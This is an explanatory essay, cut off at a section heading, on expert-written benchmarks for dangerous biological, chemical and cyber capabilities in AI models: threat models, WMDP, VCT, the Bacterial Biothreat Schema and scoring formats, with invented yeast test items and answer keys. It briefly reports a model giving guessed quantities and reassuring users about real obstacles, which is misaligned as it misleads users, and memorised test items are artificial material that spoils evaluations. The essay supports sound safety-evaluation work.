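# Expert-Written Test Questions for Dangerous AI Capabilities: Threat Models, Independent Review and Limits

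## What these question sets are and what they are used for

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do things that would help someone cause serious harm. One common kind is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a fixed scoring method. Domain experts, people with professional training or experience in the field, write the questions on subjects closely related to biological weapons, chemical weapons or cyberattacks. The model's developer or an outside evaluator gives them to the model and scores the answers. The results usually appear in a model report (also called a system card or model card), where the developer describes a new model and its tests. Most developers of the most capable models now publish their tests for chemical and biological misuse this way, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), which compares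 three such reports.

Developers ask models about dangerous subjects because the knowledge is dual-use, meaning it can serve legitimate work or cause harm. A model that can help a student rescue a failed cell culture can also help someone who intends harm. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes two worries, that models could help people with minimal expertise recreate known biological threats and that they could help highly skilled people make weapons. It adds that access to laboratories and sensitive materials remains a barrier, though not an absolute one. Both worries are about uplift, which is how much better someone does with the model than with other sources such as web search.

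### What the answers decide

Companies use the scores in their safety policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels of capability. The company does not deploy a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) pairs capability thresholds with safeguards. One threshold covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make known chemical or biological weapons. For these models, Anthropic promises filters that screen conversations, controls on who gets an exemption from the filters, and security against theft of the model. A higher threshold covers models that could replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need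 to develop a new weapon.

OpenAI's Astra went through this process in 2026. In August, OpenAI reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on test results and expert assessments, it could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity. It tightened its security controls and paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet them. In September, OpenAI (2026) released the model as GPT-6 Astra, its first at the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* described a plan to open advanced cybersecurity work to a group of testers first.

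OpenAI had already reasoned this way about biology. In the system card for *ChatGPT agent*, it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm, but it switched on the safeguards for High capability. Both then and in August, OpenAI acted because it could not show that a capability was absent. Acting on that basis requires much less evidence than showing that the capability is present.

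Test results can also affect how a model is released. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is available to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos.

These decisions do not rest on a fixed pass mark. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give highly specific detail in advance about which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. Policies across the industry are no more precise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The best policy scored 34% and the median was 18%, and vague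 wording often made it hard to predict what a company would do. The policies still now carry some legal weight. Signatories of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must supply one, and California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own policy, though what counts as a violation remains unclear.

### An item and its parts

An item is one question or task in a benchmark, plus whatever the evaluator needs to score it. For a multiple-choice question, the evaluator needs an answer key, which lists the answer or answers that count as correct. The item below is invented and harmless.

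*Question.* A student grows baker's yeast at 30 °C in a bottle filled to the neck. An airlock lets gas escape but keeps air out. The liquid contains sugar and plenty of every other nutrient. The yeast uses up all the sugar, but the student collects less yeast than hoped. Which one change would most increase the yeast grown from the same amount of sugar?

- A. Warm the bottle to 45 °C.
- B. Keep the bottle in the dark.
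- C. Move the liquid to a large, loosely covered flask and shake it throughout.
- D. Leave the liquid in the bottle for another week after the sugar runs out.

*Answer key.* C.

Shaking a loosely covered flask brings in air. Oxygen lets yeast break sugar down completely, which yields far more energy and so more new cells per gram of sugar. Without it, yeast ferments most of the sugar into alcohol and carbon dioxide. The other changes do not help, because 45 °C is too hot for baker's yeast to grow, darkness makes no useful difference, and yeast in an airless bottle with no sugar has nothing to grow on.

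An evaluator could instead remove the options and let the model answer in its own words. The evaluator then needs a rubric, a list of criteria for grading the answer. For the yeast item, the rubric might give one point for saying to let in air and one for explaining why air produces more cells per gram of sugar, but neither if the answer also recommends 45 °C.

A good question about a dangerous step, with its correct answer attached, can be an information hazard, which is a risk of harm from spreading true information. Many authors therefore write proxy questions, which are less sensitive questions whose correct answers they expect to correlate with hazardous knowledge. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) collected questions on precursors, neighbours and components of hazardous knowledge, and left out the most sensitive material.

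### From a threat model to a judgement of risk

To get from a count of right answers to a measure of danger, an evaluator relies on a chain of inference from threat model to capability, item, score and finally judgement of risk. The yeast item can illustrate this chain if we suppose that yeast in bulk were a weapon.

A threat model describes who might cause harm, by what route, and what help from an AI model would matter. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for what model reports should disclose, includes a sample threat model of a small group with at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000, for whom specialised laboratory technique is a major barrier. The barrier determines which capability to test, in this case expert advice on technique. In the yeast example, the threat would be an amateur who has sugar and a bottle but doesn't know that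 air matters. The barrier has to be real for the test to be relevant to the threat. If the amateur's actual difficulty were getting sugar, a model that explains aeration perfectly would add almost no risk.

The questions then have to require that capability, and the set as a whole has to cover it. Someone who has grown yeast will choose C, but so will a model that has only learned one textbook sentence about oxygen and couldn't help with a real flask that smells wrong. Coverage can also be poor. As an example of good reporting, McCaslin and colleagues wrote a sample disclosure that about 30% of an imaginary test's questions concern a narrow group of techniques that most misuse would probably not involve. Proxy questions also depend on the assumption that models that know the neighbouring material tend to know the hazardous material too.

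A test score measures a model's capability accurately only if the answer key is right and the model answered as well as it could. Models often fall short of the second condition because developers train them to refuse dangerous requests. In an April 2026 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that builds such tests, included comparison figures showing that an older Anthropic model, Opus 4, refused more than 90% of the questions in a test on human pathogens. Marking refusals as wrong answers would understate a model's capability, so developers often test a "helpful-only" version, one without the training to refuse. Anthropic took several scores in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 from an earlier helpful-only version, and noted that even this version occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the biology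 tasks.

The last step is to judge the score, which requires something to compare it with. Often that is a human baseline, the score that a described group of people gets on the same items under stated conditions. On SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, while the experts averaged 0.221. The model also scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, passing the 0.80 mark that Anthropic had set for them. Anthropic concluded only that the model's capabilities "may cross" its threshold for known weapons, and applied the safeguards as a precaution. That caution seems right, because the threshold is about whether a person could get through a long, failure-prone process with the model's help, and the test did not require the experts to carry out such a process.

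Evaluators call a result a "rule-out" if it is strong evidence that a model lacks a capability, and a "rule-in" if it is strong evidence that the model has it. Rule-outs are easier to get, because a model that fails a test much easier than the real activity very likely lacks the capability, while a pass leaves the question open. In the sample text from McCaslin and colleagues, a score below 60%, the level of novices with an undergraduate science education, rules out expert skill at troubleshooting experiments. A score of 60% or more is some evidence of the skill and a reason to test further. McCaslin and colleagues want evaluators to set such thresholds before running the test, because evaluators who set them afterwards could too easily choose convenient ones.

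Anthropic has since moved away from this vocabulary. It explains in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview that its revised policy puts more weight on an overall risk assessment and less on whether one test rules a threshold in or out.

### Red-teaming and uplift trials

Question sets are one of three methods that model reports commonly describe side by side. In red-teaming, another of the three, experts probe a model freely, following up on its answers and trying different approaches. Three scientists from SecureBio spent about 22 hours red-teaming GPT-5.5. The method can expose faults that nobody thought to write a question about. Experts who probed Mythos 5.1 for Anthropic found that it gave quantities that proved to be guesses and reassured users about real obstacles until challenged. The weakness of red-teaming is that it relies on individual judgement. Two of Anthropic's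 chemistry experts rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, while a third gave it zero on a scale from 0 to 4.

An uplift trial compares people who work with a model to people who work without it. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports a trial that randomly assigned experts and novices to answer questions about biological threats with help from the internet, from GPT-4o, or from a research version trained not to refuse. Such a trial estimates uplift directly, while a question set gives only indirect evidence of it. Trials are slow, so Anthropic ran its trial for Mythos Preview on an earlier version of the model. It now sometimes skips such trials for models that do not advance the frontier.

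Once written, a question set is cheap to run on every new model, and readers can compare its scores across models. This makes it worth having but does not justify relying on it alone. Anthropic, which uses all three methods, calls its automated tests "necessary but not sufficient" for judging the chemical and biological risk of its most capable models.

### A short history

Developers commissioned the early question sets and kept them private. OpenAI was still doing this in August 2024, when it described questions and rubrics designed with Gryphon Scientific, a firm with experience of dangerous biological agents in national-security work. Li and colleagues objected that private testing held back outside research on reducing the risk. In March 2024 they released the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP, a public set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and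 computer security that had cost more than $200,000 to develop. The sets that followed in 2025 were harder and closer to practical laboratory work. The Virology Capabilities Test, with 322 questions, focuses on troubleshooting experiments and draws on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people seldom write down. Models soon did well on these too. By April 2026 Anthropic had reported that Mythos Preview saturated many of its most objective tests, meaning that scores were too high to tell models apart. Evaluators increasingly use task-based sets, in which a model works through a problem with software tools instead of answering a question. However, GPT-5.5 refused so many tasks in one of these sets that SecureBio could draw few conclusions from the rest.

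## Turning a threat model into a list of topics

An evaluator choosing test questions needs a threat model detailed enough to rule out some topics. The general idea that someone might make a weapon with AI would justify a question about anything in a microbiology textbook. McCaslin and colleagues expect a model report to state three things about each threat model: the type of actor, the vector of misuse (for example a known or a novel pathogen, a virus or a bacterium) and the AI capability of concern. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidance from the US standards agency NIST, recommends that developers also write down the chain of tasks that leads to the harm and how far a model could help with each one.

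### From actor and route to topic

The actor's skills and resources determine which parts of the work are hard, and so which questions are worth asking. Companies do not always specify both. Google DeepMind's threshold for weapons of mass destruction, as quoted in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), covers help to "low to medium resourced actors" but does not mention expertise, so a question writer would have to infer the actor's level of skill. One capability can also belong to several threat models. NIST gives the example of software that finds security flaws automatically, which a criminal group and a national government might use in different ways.

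The route determines which stages need questions because, as NIST points out, a model can help with only some of the tasks in a chain. Others depend on equipment, distribution or complicated work in the physical world. The kind of help that matters determines the form of the question, since a test of factual recall is a poor guide to whether a model can fix a failing experiment.

The sample disclosure by McCaslin and colleagues shows how a threat model leads to a particular test. Its threat model is a small group of novices held back by laboratory technique. The imaginary developer's consultants often describe troubleshooting as a necessary step that takes highly specific knowledge, so the developer picks a test in which the model reads a short description of a virology experiment and answers troubleshooting questions. The test leaves out pathogens with a history as weapons, a gap acknowledged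 in the sample text. If the actors were trained virologists, technique would be a much smaller barrier and the test would reveal much less about the risk.

### WMDP's three threat models

Li and colleagues built WMDP from three threat models, one for each field, each describing an attack as a series of stages. The biology model starts with ideation, then repeats a loop of design, build, test and learn, and ends with release. They concentrated on agents that could cause a pandemic because they expected most of the new risk to come from them. They aimed for topics at every stage, but their account doesn't name any for design. They covered release mainly through historical cases because they thought further questions about releasing a pandemic agent were too sensitive for a public set.

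*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a technical report on the risks of leading models, sorts the questions differently. It includes WMDP's biology questions in a group of tests that it places mainly at the ideation and design stages. Matching a question to a stage is a matter of judgement, so a neat diagram of stages doesn't prove that the questions cover them.

The computer security model has four stages: reconnaissance, weaponization (which includes finding the vulnerability), exploitation and post-exploitation. Li and colleagues deliberately put 1,455 of the 2,225 questions (65%) into weaponization and only 21 into reconnaissance. Weaponization is often the hardest part of an attack and can take skilled people years, but once someone has packaged an exploit, much less skilled attackers can use it. They also thought language models could help a lot at this stage,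 because models handle large amounts of messy data well.

For chemistry, the stages are procurement, synthesis, purification and validation, transport, and deployment. The authors assumed that an attacker would have to work outside regulated laboratories and without the large chemical suppliers. The 412 chemistry questions are spread thinly across these stages. General knowledge is the largest category, with 130 questions. Purification has 20, so a single answer changes the score for that stage by five percentage points.

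A common objection to the biology questions is that knowledge is not the real obstacle, since an attacker also has to get reagents and equipment. Li and colleagues reply that laboratory automation and outsourcing may weaken those obstacles, that some kinds of knowledge help people get round them, and that knowing about more dangerous agents raises the expected harm even if the obstacles remain. These replies justify asking the questions, but they don't establish how much difference a model's knowledge would make at each step, which NIST wants developers to work out.

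### Precursors, neighbours and components

To avoid the most dangerous material within their chosen topics, the WMDP writers used three kinds of proxy question. A precursor question covers knowledge that leads towards the hazardous knowledge. A neighbour question covers safer material from the same area. A component question covers one part of something that is dangerous as a whole.

Suppose again that yeast stands in for a weapon, and that the hazardous knowledge is how to grow it by the tonne. A precursor question might be about how yeast uses oxygen. A neighbour question might be about growing a harmless mould in a medium-sized tank, and a component question might be about keeping a large tank cool.

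Li and colleagues give an example of each kind from a different field. In biology, research on making existing pathogens more dangerous is a precursor to developing new ones. In chemistry, questions on topics such as synthesis range from harmless to very hazardous, so the writers collected questions near the boundary. In computer security, they asked about the parts of a cyberweapon and preferred parts with mainly offensive uses, because many other parts also have legitimate uses.

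A model can know a precursor and nothing beyond it. Li and colleagues also warn that a model with a high score may lack the reasoning to combine its knowledge into a working sequence. They checked whether the biology proxies track more hazardous knowledge by giving two openly available models both the public questions and 122 biology questions they had removed during writing as too sensitive. Each model scored about the same on both sets, before and after a procedure that strips hazardous knowledge from a model. This is decent evidence for the proxies in biology, but it comes from only two models, both released in 2023. The removed questions also came from the same project as the public ones, so a model that was good at that style of question would have done well on both sets.

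### The Bacterial Biothreat Schema

Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I*, worked out their threat model in much finer detail before writing any test questions. Their Bacterial Biothreat Schema is a pilot that covers only bacteria. It divides an attack into categories (broad areas of activity such as acquisition), elements (parts of a category) and tasks (specific activities). Each task has queries, which are questions an adversary might ask to complete it. The team later turned the queries into prompts, the exact wording given to a model.

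The team drafted the categories from the literature and its own experience. Ten biosecurity experts then reviewed the draft, looking especially for missing or misconceived parts. Their current and former employers include the FBI's directorate for weapons of mass destruction, the US National Intelligence Council and the University of Birmingham's institute of microbiology. The result was 9 categories and 27 elements.

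The review also changed how the authors pictured an attack. They had started from the usual "biothreat chain", in which each step leads to the next, but soon found that a plot often loops back on itself and can take several alternative paths. For instance, the choice of agent can influence the choice of target, and the reverse. So they dropped the word "chain" and called the result a schema. This distinction affects how to interpret a model's score. Failing at one step of a chain would suggest that the model can't help with the attack as a whole, but if there are other paths, failing every question about one of them is much less reassuring.

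The same ten experts then listed the tasks, which came to 117 after the team merged duplicates. The team asked them to leave out activities common to many kinds of terrorism and to include only requirements that would hold for at least five years. The experts marked each task as essential or merely helpful, and as technical, operational (such as planning and secrecy) or both. They also guessed how much a language model could contribute to each task. The team has published only samples of the list because the full version could serve as a blueprint.

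Seven experts and eight non-experts wrote the queries. The non-experts were graduate students or people of similar ability with little or no technical background in biology. Ackerman and colleagues included them because an adversary without training would ask different questions from a microbiologist. At least three writers, including one expert, worked on each task. If the experts had thought a model could help extensively with a task, five writers worked on it, including two experts. The instructions suggested 5 to 15 queries per writer for each task. The writers produced 2,991 queries in total, or about 26 per task.

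The researchers cut these queries to 1,361. They removed queries that nobody could understand and queries that anyone could easily answer without AI, since a model adds little by answering those. They merged queries that asked the same thing in different words. They also took out questions about terrorism in general, which they kept for possible use in other benchmarks, and set aside some queries that were specific enough to be prompts already. These steps eliminated more than half of the original queries, but the researchers do not report how many they cut for each reason.

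| Category | Elements | Tasks | Queries kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision to use a biological weapon | 3 | 15 | 181 |
| Target selection | 2 | 7 | 91 |
| Agent selection | 2 | 8 | 133 |
| Acquisition | 5 | 24 | 279 |
| Production | 4 | 20 | 268 |
| Weaponization | 3 | 10 | 113 |
| Delivery and execution | 4 | 15 | 171 |
| Attack enhancement | 1 | 5 | 30 |
| Operational security | 3 | 13 | 95 |
| **Total** | **27** | **117** | **1,361** |

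About 30% of the queries concern the first three categories, in which the adversary is still making decisions. Ackerman and colleagues included these because access to a model could make someone more confident of success and so more likely to try. Otherwise, the counts shouldn't be read as a ranking of importance. Every task went to several writers with a suggested number of queries each, so categories that the experts had split into more tasks tended to get more queries. *BioVeil MATRIX* (2026), a study of weaknesses in AI systems that do biological research, makes the related criticism that the approach has no explicit scale for how much a given kind of help increases the danger. The experts' labels for essential and helpful tasks are the closest thing to such a scale.

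### Three objections to earlier sets

Ackerman and colleagues designed the schema to correct three faults they saw in existing benchmarks, of which they discuss WMDP most directly. They count 1,273 biology questions in WMDP, but the 4,157-question version has 1,520. Their criticisms are worth checking against what Li and colleagues designed WMDP to do.

One complaint is that earlier sets include many questions without connecting them to the tasks of an attack. Suppose a model fails 75% of the questions on tacit knowledge, but the 25% it gets right add up to fairly complete instructions for one task. The score looks reassuring even though the model could help a great deal with that task. Overlapping questions can exaggerate a model's progress, because if 10 or 20 questions depend on the same knowledge, a single improvement counts 10 or 20 times.

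Calling WMDP's questions "unconnected" is a little unfair, because they came out of threat models, and the chemistry and computer security categories mostly follow the stages of an attack. But WMDP doesn't divide its categories into tasks, and several of the biology categories are simply fields of research, so the results don't show whether a model knows enough to finish any particular task. Li and colleagues preferred breadth partly because, they argued, the private tests of the time covered only a few specific routes, so a low score didn't rule out the others. They also wanted a public set for testing methods that remove hazardous knowledge from models, and such methods have to work across a whole field. WMDP's design makes sense for that purpose, but I think the criticism that its questions are unconnected is correct when WMDP is used to judge risk.

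One criticism of earlier question sets is that they treat all adversaries alike. A state programme already has trained people and might ask about the newest techniques or industrial-scale production. A small extremist cell would settle for any agent it could acquire. Ackerman and colleagues consider low-skilled actors especially important because they are more likely to attempt an attack, gain more from a model and can still do a lot of harm. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues for reporting uplift separately for different groups and levels of expertise. A lone actor gains information but still struggles with the physical work, while an organised group can pool its skills and make better use of the same information. A state may gain less in relative terms, but even a modest improvement could have larger consequences.

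WMDP does consider less skilled attackers. The biology questions include 152 on "expanding access", the chemistry threat model assumes someone without a proper laboratory, and the emphasis on weaponization in computer security is based partly on what happens when unskilled people obtain finished exploits. But the biology questions focus mainly on pandemic agents, which supports the charge that WMDP leans towards high-end threats, and the published categories do not separate questions by actor. The schema is only a partial improvement. It brought in non-experts, but its published counts are also by category and do not show how many queries suit a small cell and how many suit a state.

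Ackerman and colleagues also object that earlier question sets leave out the parts of an attack that are not strictly biological, such as choosing a target and staying hidden. This is true of WMDP's biology questions, apart from some material on historical attacks and on getting round controls, but 121 of its 412 chemistry questions (29%) concern procurement, deployment and avoiding detection. The gap in biology is also partly deliberate. Li and colleagues planned to publish every question, whereas Ackerman and colleagues could cover operations more thoroughly because they planned to share the details only with vetted users. An evaluator probably can't cover every part of an attack and also publish all the questions.

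Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025) added two more objections in the third paper of the series, *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*. The first is that existing sets check whether an answer is right but ignore uplift over ordinary sources. WMDP is open to this criticism, since Li and colleagues write that some of its topics consist mainly of knowledge that a low-skilled actor can readily find online. The second concerns proxies that replace a traditional weapons agent with a safer relative. There may be less public information about laboratory work with the controlled pathogen but much more about its history as a weapon, so a model trained on this material could be better or worse at the real subject than at the substitute. This problem is especially serious for neighbour questions. The finished benchmark of 1,010 prompts can include the traditional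 agents because it comes without model answers, which lowers the information hazard.

### Why a total of 50 can be less worrying than 40

Ackerman and colleagues illustrate the problem with total scores by comparing two imaginary models, each given 100 questions in ten groups of ten. One model answers 4 questions correctly in every group, for a total of 40. The other answers every question correctly in five groups and none in the other five, for a total of 50. Judged by total score, the second model is more dangerous.

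In their version, the groups stand for different measures of risk. The model with 50 gets perfect scores for accuracy and novelty but zero for potential damage and uplift. It may therefore be correct and original about things that would hardly help an attacker, while the model with 40 scores above zero on every measure. Ackerman and colleagues do not say which is worse, but they argue that the total leaves out the information a reader would need to decide.

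If the groups stand for tasks, the same example also shows why the adversary matters. Suppose an attack requires all ten tasks, and the attacker always succeeds at those they can already do. For each task where they need the model, their probability of success equals the share of questions the model answered in that group.

| What the attacker can already do | Chance with the model that answers 40 | Chance with the model that answers 50 |
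|---|---|---|
| None of the tasks | 0.4¹⁰, about 1 in 10,000 | 0 |
| The five tasks on which the 50-answer model fails | 0.4⁵, about 1% | 100% |
| The five tasks on which the 50-answer model succeeds | 0.4⁵, about 1% | 0 |

For an attacker who can do nothing alone, the model with 40 is slightly more dangerous, because the other one is certain to leave five tasks undone. For someone whose skills fill exactly those gaps, the model with 50 supplies everything else. Only the attacker differs between the rows, since the models' answers stay the same. These probabilities are far too simple, because real tasks are not independent, people can look things up elsewhere, and answering 40% of a task's questions correctly may be useless if the other 60% are essential. Each complication is another reason to look at the groups separately.

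Scores for individual tasks will be rough, however, because 1,010 prompts spread over 117 tasks average fewer than nine per task. Scores for the nine categories would be steadier, but a category contains many tasks, so its score can hide uneven results across them, just as a total score can.

### The limits of imagining an adversary

This process depends on people who are not attackers imagining what attackers would do. As far as Ackerman and colleagues know, nobody involved in designing such benchmarks has developed, planned or carried out a biological attack. Designers therefore have to rely on past cases and deduction. Ackerman and colleagues cite Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who argue that such an evaluation works only if the evaluators are at least as good as the adversaries at finding harmful uses. Adversaries may have stronger motives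 than evaluators to look for a path nobody has thought of.

Ackerman and colleagues reply that they chose experts who had assessed real threats for governments or studied past cases, and who probably know more about the history of biological weapons than most attackers would. I find this more persuasive for familiar paths than for new ones, where knowing the history might narrow the imagination and undiscovered plots leave no cases to study. Including non-experts among the query writers only partly solves this, because at least two of them were graduate students of terrorism, who were novices in biology but not in the subject of attacks.

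There is also no independent check on whether the list is complete. The same ten experts reviewed the categories and wrote the tasks, and the paper cites them as having validated the schema. A second group could have made its own list separately to show how much the two overlap. NIST recommends that developers record how they judged the coverage of their threat profiles to be adequate, and agreement among ten experts is fairly weak support for that judgment. But developers can improve on this only so far because, as NIST also notes, realistically imitating an attacker may be too dangerous or unethical.

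Technology adds to the uncertainty. The schema does not cover automated laboratories or specialised biological AI tools, and it leaves a fuller treatment of AI agents to later work. The *ABC-Bench* paper (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), which presents a set of biology tasks for AI agents, recommends that threat models draw on both past bioterrorist attempts and what new technology will make possible. It also recommends matching tasks to the steps of one pathway, so that the results together give some idea of whether a model could complete all of it. Its own three tasks follow a single pathway, but the paper acknowledges that they do not test every step.

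For these reasons Ackerman and colleagues do not think that benchmarks are enough on their own. They want evaluators to combine them with red-teaming.

### Starting from treaties and regulations

A team can choose topics with much less guessing about adversaries. *DRYLAB-Bench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI models can design hazardous mutations. The team based its topics on public documents, distilling eight categories of risk from the Biological Weapons Convention, World Health Organization guidance, two US executive orders and the EU's AI Act. Two computational biologists led the design of the scenarios, using language models as assistants, and another expert reviewed them. The team kept only scenarios for which existing databases contained good laboratory measurements for scoring the model's designs, which left thirty.

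The categories in *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), a set on national security and public safety, likewise correspond to US, South Korean and international laws. Readers can compare such categories with the documents behind them, which is impossible for most of the 117 tasks in the schema. But a treaty or law mainly identifies outcomes that governments want to prevent. It doesn't specify which actor to worry about, what that actor already knows or which step is hardest. The need for existing data probably also shaped the coverage of *DRYLAB-Bench*. Two of its eight categories have six scenarios each, while the one on agriculture and ecology has only one.

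## Writing the questions and choosing which to keep

Once an evaluator has chosen topics, specialists write candidate questions, and the evaluator then discards many of them. SecureBio kept 322 of the more than 500 questions that virologists submitted for its Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). The team behind the Bacterial Biothreat Schema kept 1,010 of more than 7,000 candidates for the Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark (B3), which is based on the schema.

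### The writers and their instructions

SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that its 68 question writers had an average of almost six years of graduate-level research in virology. SecureBio had asked for at least one. Some writers responded to emails, and others joined after talking to SecureBio's staff at a virology conference, where the project was easier to explain. They drew their questions from problems in their own laboratories. SecureBio wanted every question to test knowledge that matters for competent laboratory work. Other experts had to confirm the answer, and a web search should not easily turn it up.

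Requiring only one year of research is lenient for an expert, but it suits this test because SecureBio was trying to capture the advice that researchers get from colleagues when an experiment fails. The virologist who wrote the account recalls getting such advice from PhD students. Someone who works at the bench every day may know more about a failing cell culture than a professor who stopped doing experiments years ago.

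Other projects are stricter about which questions they keep. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* presents 542 prompts that 15 PhD-level experts wrote by hand and approved by consensus over three rounds. BioTIER tests whether a model refuses the right requests, so the experts had to agree on which requests are dangerous as well as on the biology.

For B3, Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II*, generated prompts through a web-based process, collected more through red-teaming and searched existing benchmarks for others. They linked every candidate to the tasks and queries in their schema, so they could tell which part of an attack it concerned. Reusing old questions saves work, but it weakens one of the advantages the team sees in B3, that developers cannot train models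 on the correct answers because those answers are not online. That may not be true of a prompt from an older benchmark that came with a public answer key.

### What a web search already answers

Both projects checked their candidate questions against ordinary web search, to keep only those that could reveal uplift. SecureBio had non-experts try the VCT questions with a search engine and dropped the ones the non-experts could answer.

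Ackerman and colleagues first removed duplicates from their 7,000 candidates. They then assessed each remaining prompt for "uplift diagnosticity", meaning whether a good answer from a model would be a sign of uplift over traditional search. After general quality checks, about one candidate in seven was left. Every prompt in the final set carries at least one of four reasons for keeping it:

- The information may not be on the web.
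- The question is too complex for simple searches and would need further analysis.
- The information is probably online, but finding all of it could take several hours.
- Traditional search gave an inaccurate answer.

The reasons correspond to different kinds of help. A model that saves someone several hours of searching is of limited use to a patient attacker, who could do the search anyway. A model that supplies something the web lacks is more worrying. An inaccurate search result is mainly a problem for novices, since a trained microbiologist might notice the mistake. B3 keeps the labels, so an evaluator can report results for each reason separately. When Ackerman and colleagues did this in a pilot with one model, experts rated 87% to 90% of the answers in each group at least mostly accurate. But only 34% of the answers in the "may not be on the web" group covered most of the necessary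 steps, compared with 42% to 44% in the other groups.

A search test can go out of date because people publish new pages and search engines now put AI-written answers above their links, which makes searching harder to distinguish from using a model. In B3, the result may also depend on the bacterium. The team tested each prompt with one bacterium but also supplies a version in which users can fill in another, and search might fail for the first but work well for the second.

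Removing questions that can be answered by search also makes the set harder than typical questions in the field. That is reasonable for measuring uplift, but a model with a low score may still be able to answer most routine questions.

### Four formats

The format of a question determines what a model has to do to get credit.

| Format | What earns credit | Main weakness | Usual scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
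| Single-answer multiple choice | Recognising the best option | The model never has to think of the answer itself | Automatic |
| Multiple-response | Judging every statement correctly | A small omission counts as complete failure | Automatic |
| Free answer with a rubric | Producing the important points unprompted | The rubric may leave out good answers | Experts or another model |
| Task with software tools | Producing a result that works | Programming skill affects the score | Often automatic |

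The original yeast question is multiple choice with one correct answer among four options, so a model that guesses will be right a quarter of the time.

In a multiple-response version, the model has to select every correct statement:

*Question.* A student grows baker's yeast at 30 °C in a full bottle with an airlock that keeps air out. The liquid contains a lot of sugar and plenty of every other nutrient. Which of these statements are correct?

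- A. Shaking the liquid in a large, loosely covered flask would give more yeast from the same sugar.
- B. In the shaken flask, the yeast would make no alcohol.
- C. In the shaken flask, the yeast could keep growing after the sugar ran out.
- D. In the sealed bottle, the yeast could keep growing after the sugar ran out.

*Answer key.* A and C.

Baker's yeast makes alcohol when sugar is abundant, even if it has plenty of air. Once the sugar is gone, it can grow on the alcohol, but only with oxygen. A model that has learned only that oxygen prevents fermentation would probably select A and B and get no credit, whereas it would have received full marks on the single-answer version.

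SecureBio's multiple-response questions have between four and ten statements. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the model report for an openly available model, gives the scoring rule as a formula:

Accuracy = (1/N) × Σ 1[Ŝᵢ = Sᵢ]

Here N is the number of questions, Sᵢ is the set of correct statements for question i, and Ŝᵢ is the set the model selected. The term in brackets is 1 if the two sets match exactly and 0 otherwise, so there is no partial credit.

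This rule makes guessing almost useless. Four statements allow 15 selections, not counting an empty one, so a random guess is right about 7% of the time. With ten statements, it is right about 0.1% of the time. The rule also lowers the scores of people and models that know a good deal. If a model judges each statement correctly 90% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will get about 66% (0.9⁴) of four-statement questions right, but only about 35% (0.9¹⁰) of ten-statement ones. So a score of 50% in this format does not mean that the model knows half the material, and scores on tests with different numbers of statements per question are hard to compare.

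Exact matching is also stricter than real troubleshooting. It marks an answer wrong whether it misses one of three useful changes, which might make no difference to an experiment, or includes one piece of bad advice, which could ruin it.

A free-answer version would describe the same sealed bottle and ask why there is so little yeast and what the student should do. The rubric could require an answer to identify the lack of air and give a workable way of letting air in. It could also fail any answer that recommends 45 °C or says that air will stop the yeast from making alcohol. The model gets no list of options to prompt it, but grading now depends heavily on the rubric's wording. If the author requires "shake the flask", a strict grader will fail a model that sensibly suggests bubbling air through the liquid.

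Rubrics can also give partial credit. *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026), a set of 149 laboratory tasks, scores each criterion 0, 1 or 2, multiplies each score by a weight for the criterion's importance, and divides the total by the maximum possible. Suppose that identifying the lack of air has a weight of 3, letting air in has 2, and explaining why air helps has 1. An answer with full credit for the first two and none for the third scores (3×2 + 2×2 + 1×0) / 12, or 83%. If the answer also recommends 45 °C, it still scores 83% unless the rubric has a criterion for that mistake. Partial credit shows smaller differences between models, but it can make a plan that would fail look nearly right.

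Evaluators can run VCT as single-answer, multiple-response or free-answer questions. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis of eight companies' biological tests by the research group Epoch AI, reports that SecureBio recommends the multiple-response format and that it was harder for models than the free-answer format. One likely reason is that a free answer can leave out points the model would get wrong, whereas a multiple-response question requires it to judge every statement.

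B3 uses free-form answers but has no answer key. Ackerman and colleagues argue that automatically checking multiple-choice answers is not enough to assess biological risk, so they have experts judge each long answer. Experts must therefore judge a new set of answers for every new model, though the team says this takes far fewer resources than red-teaming.

### SecureBio's family of tests

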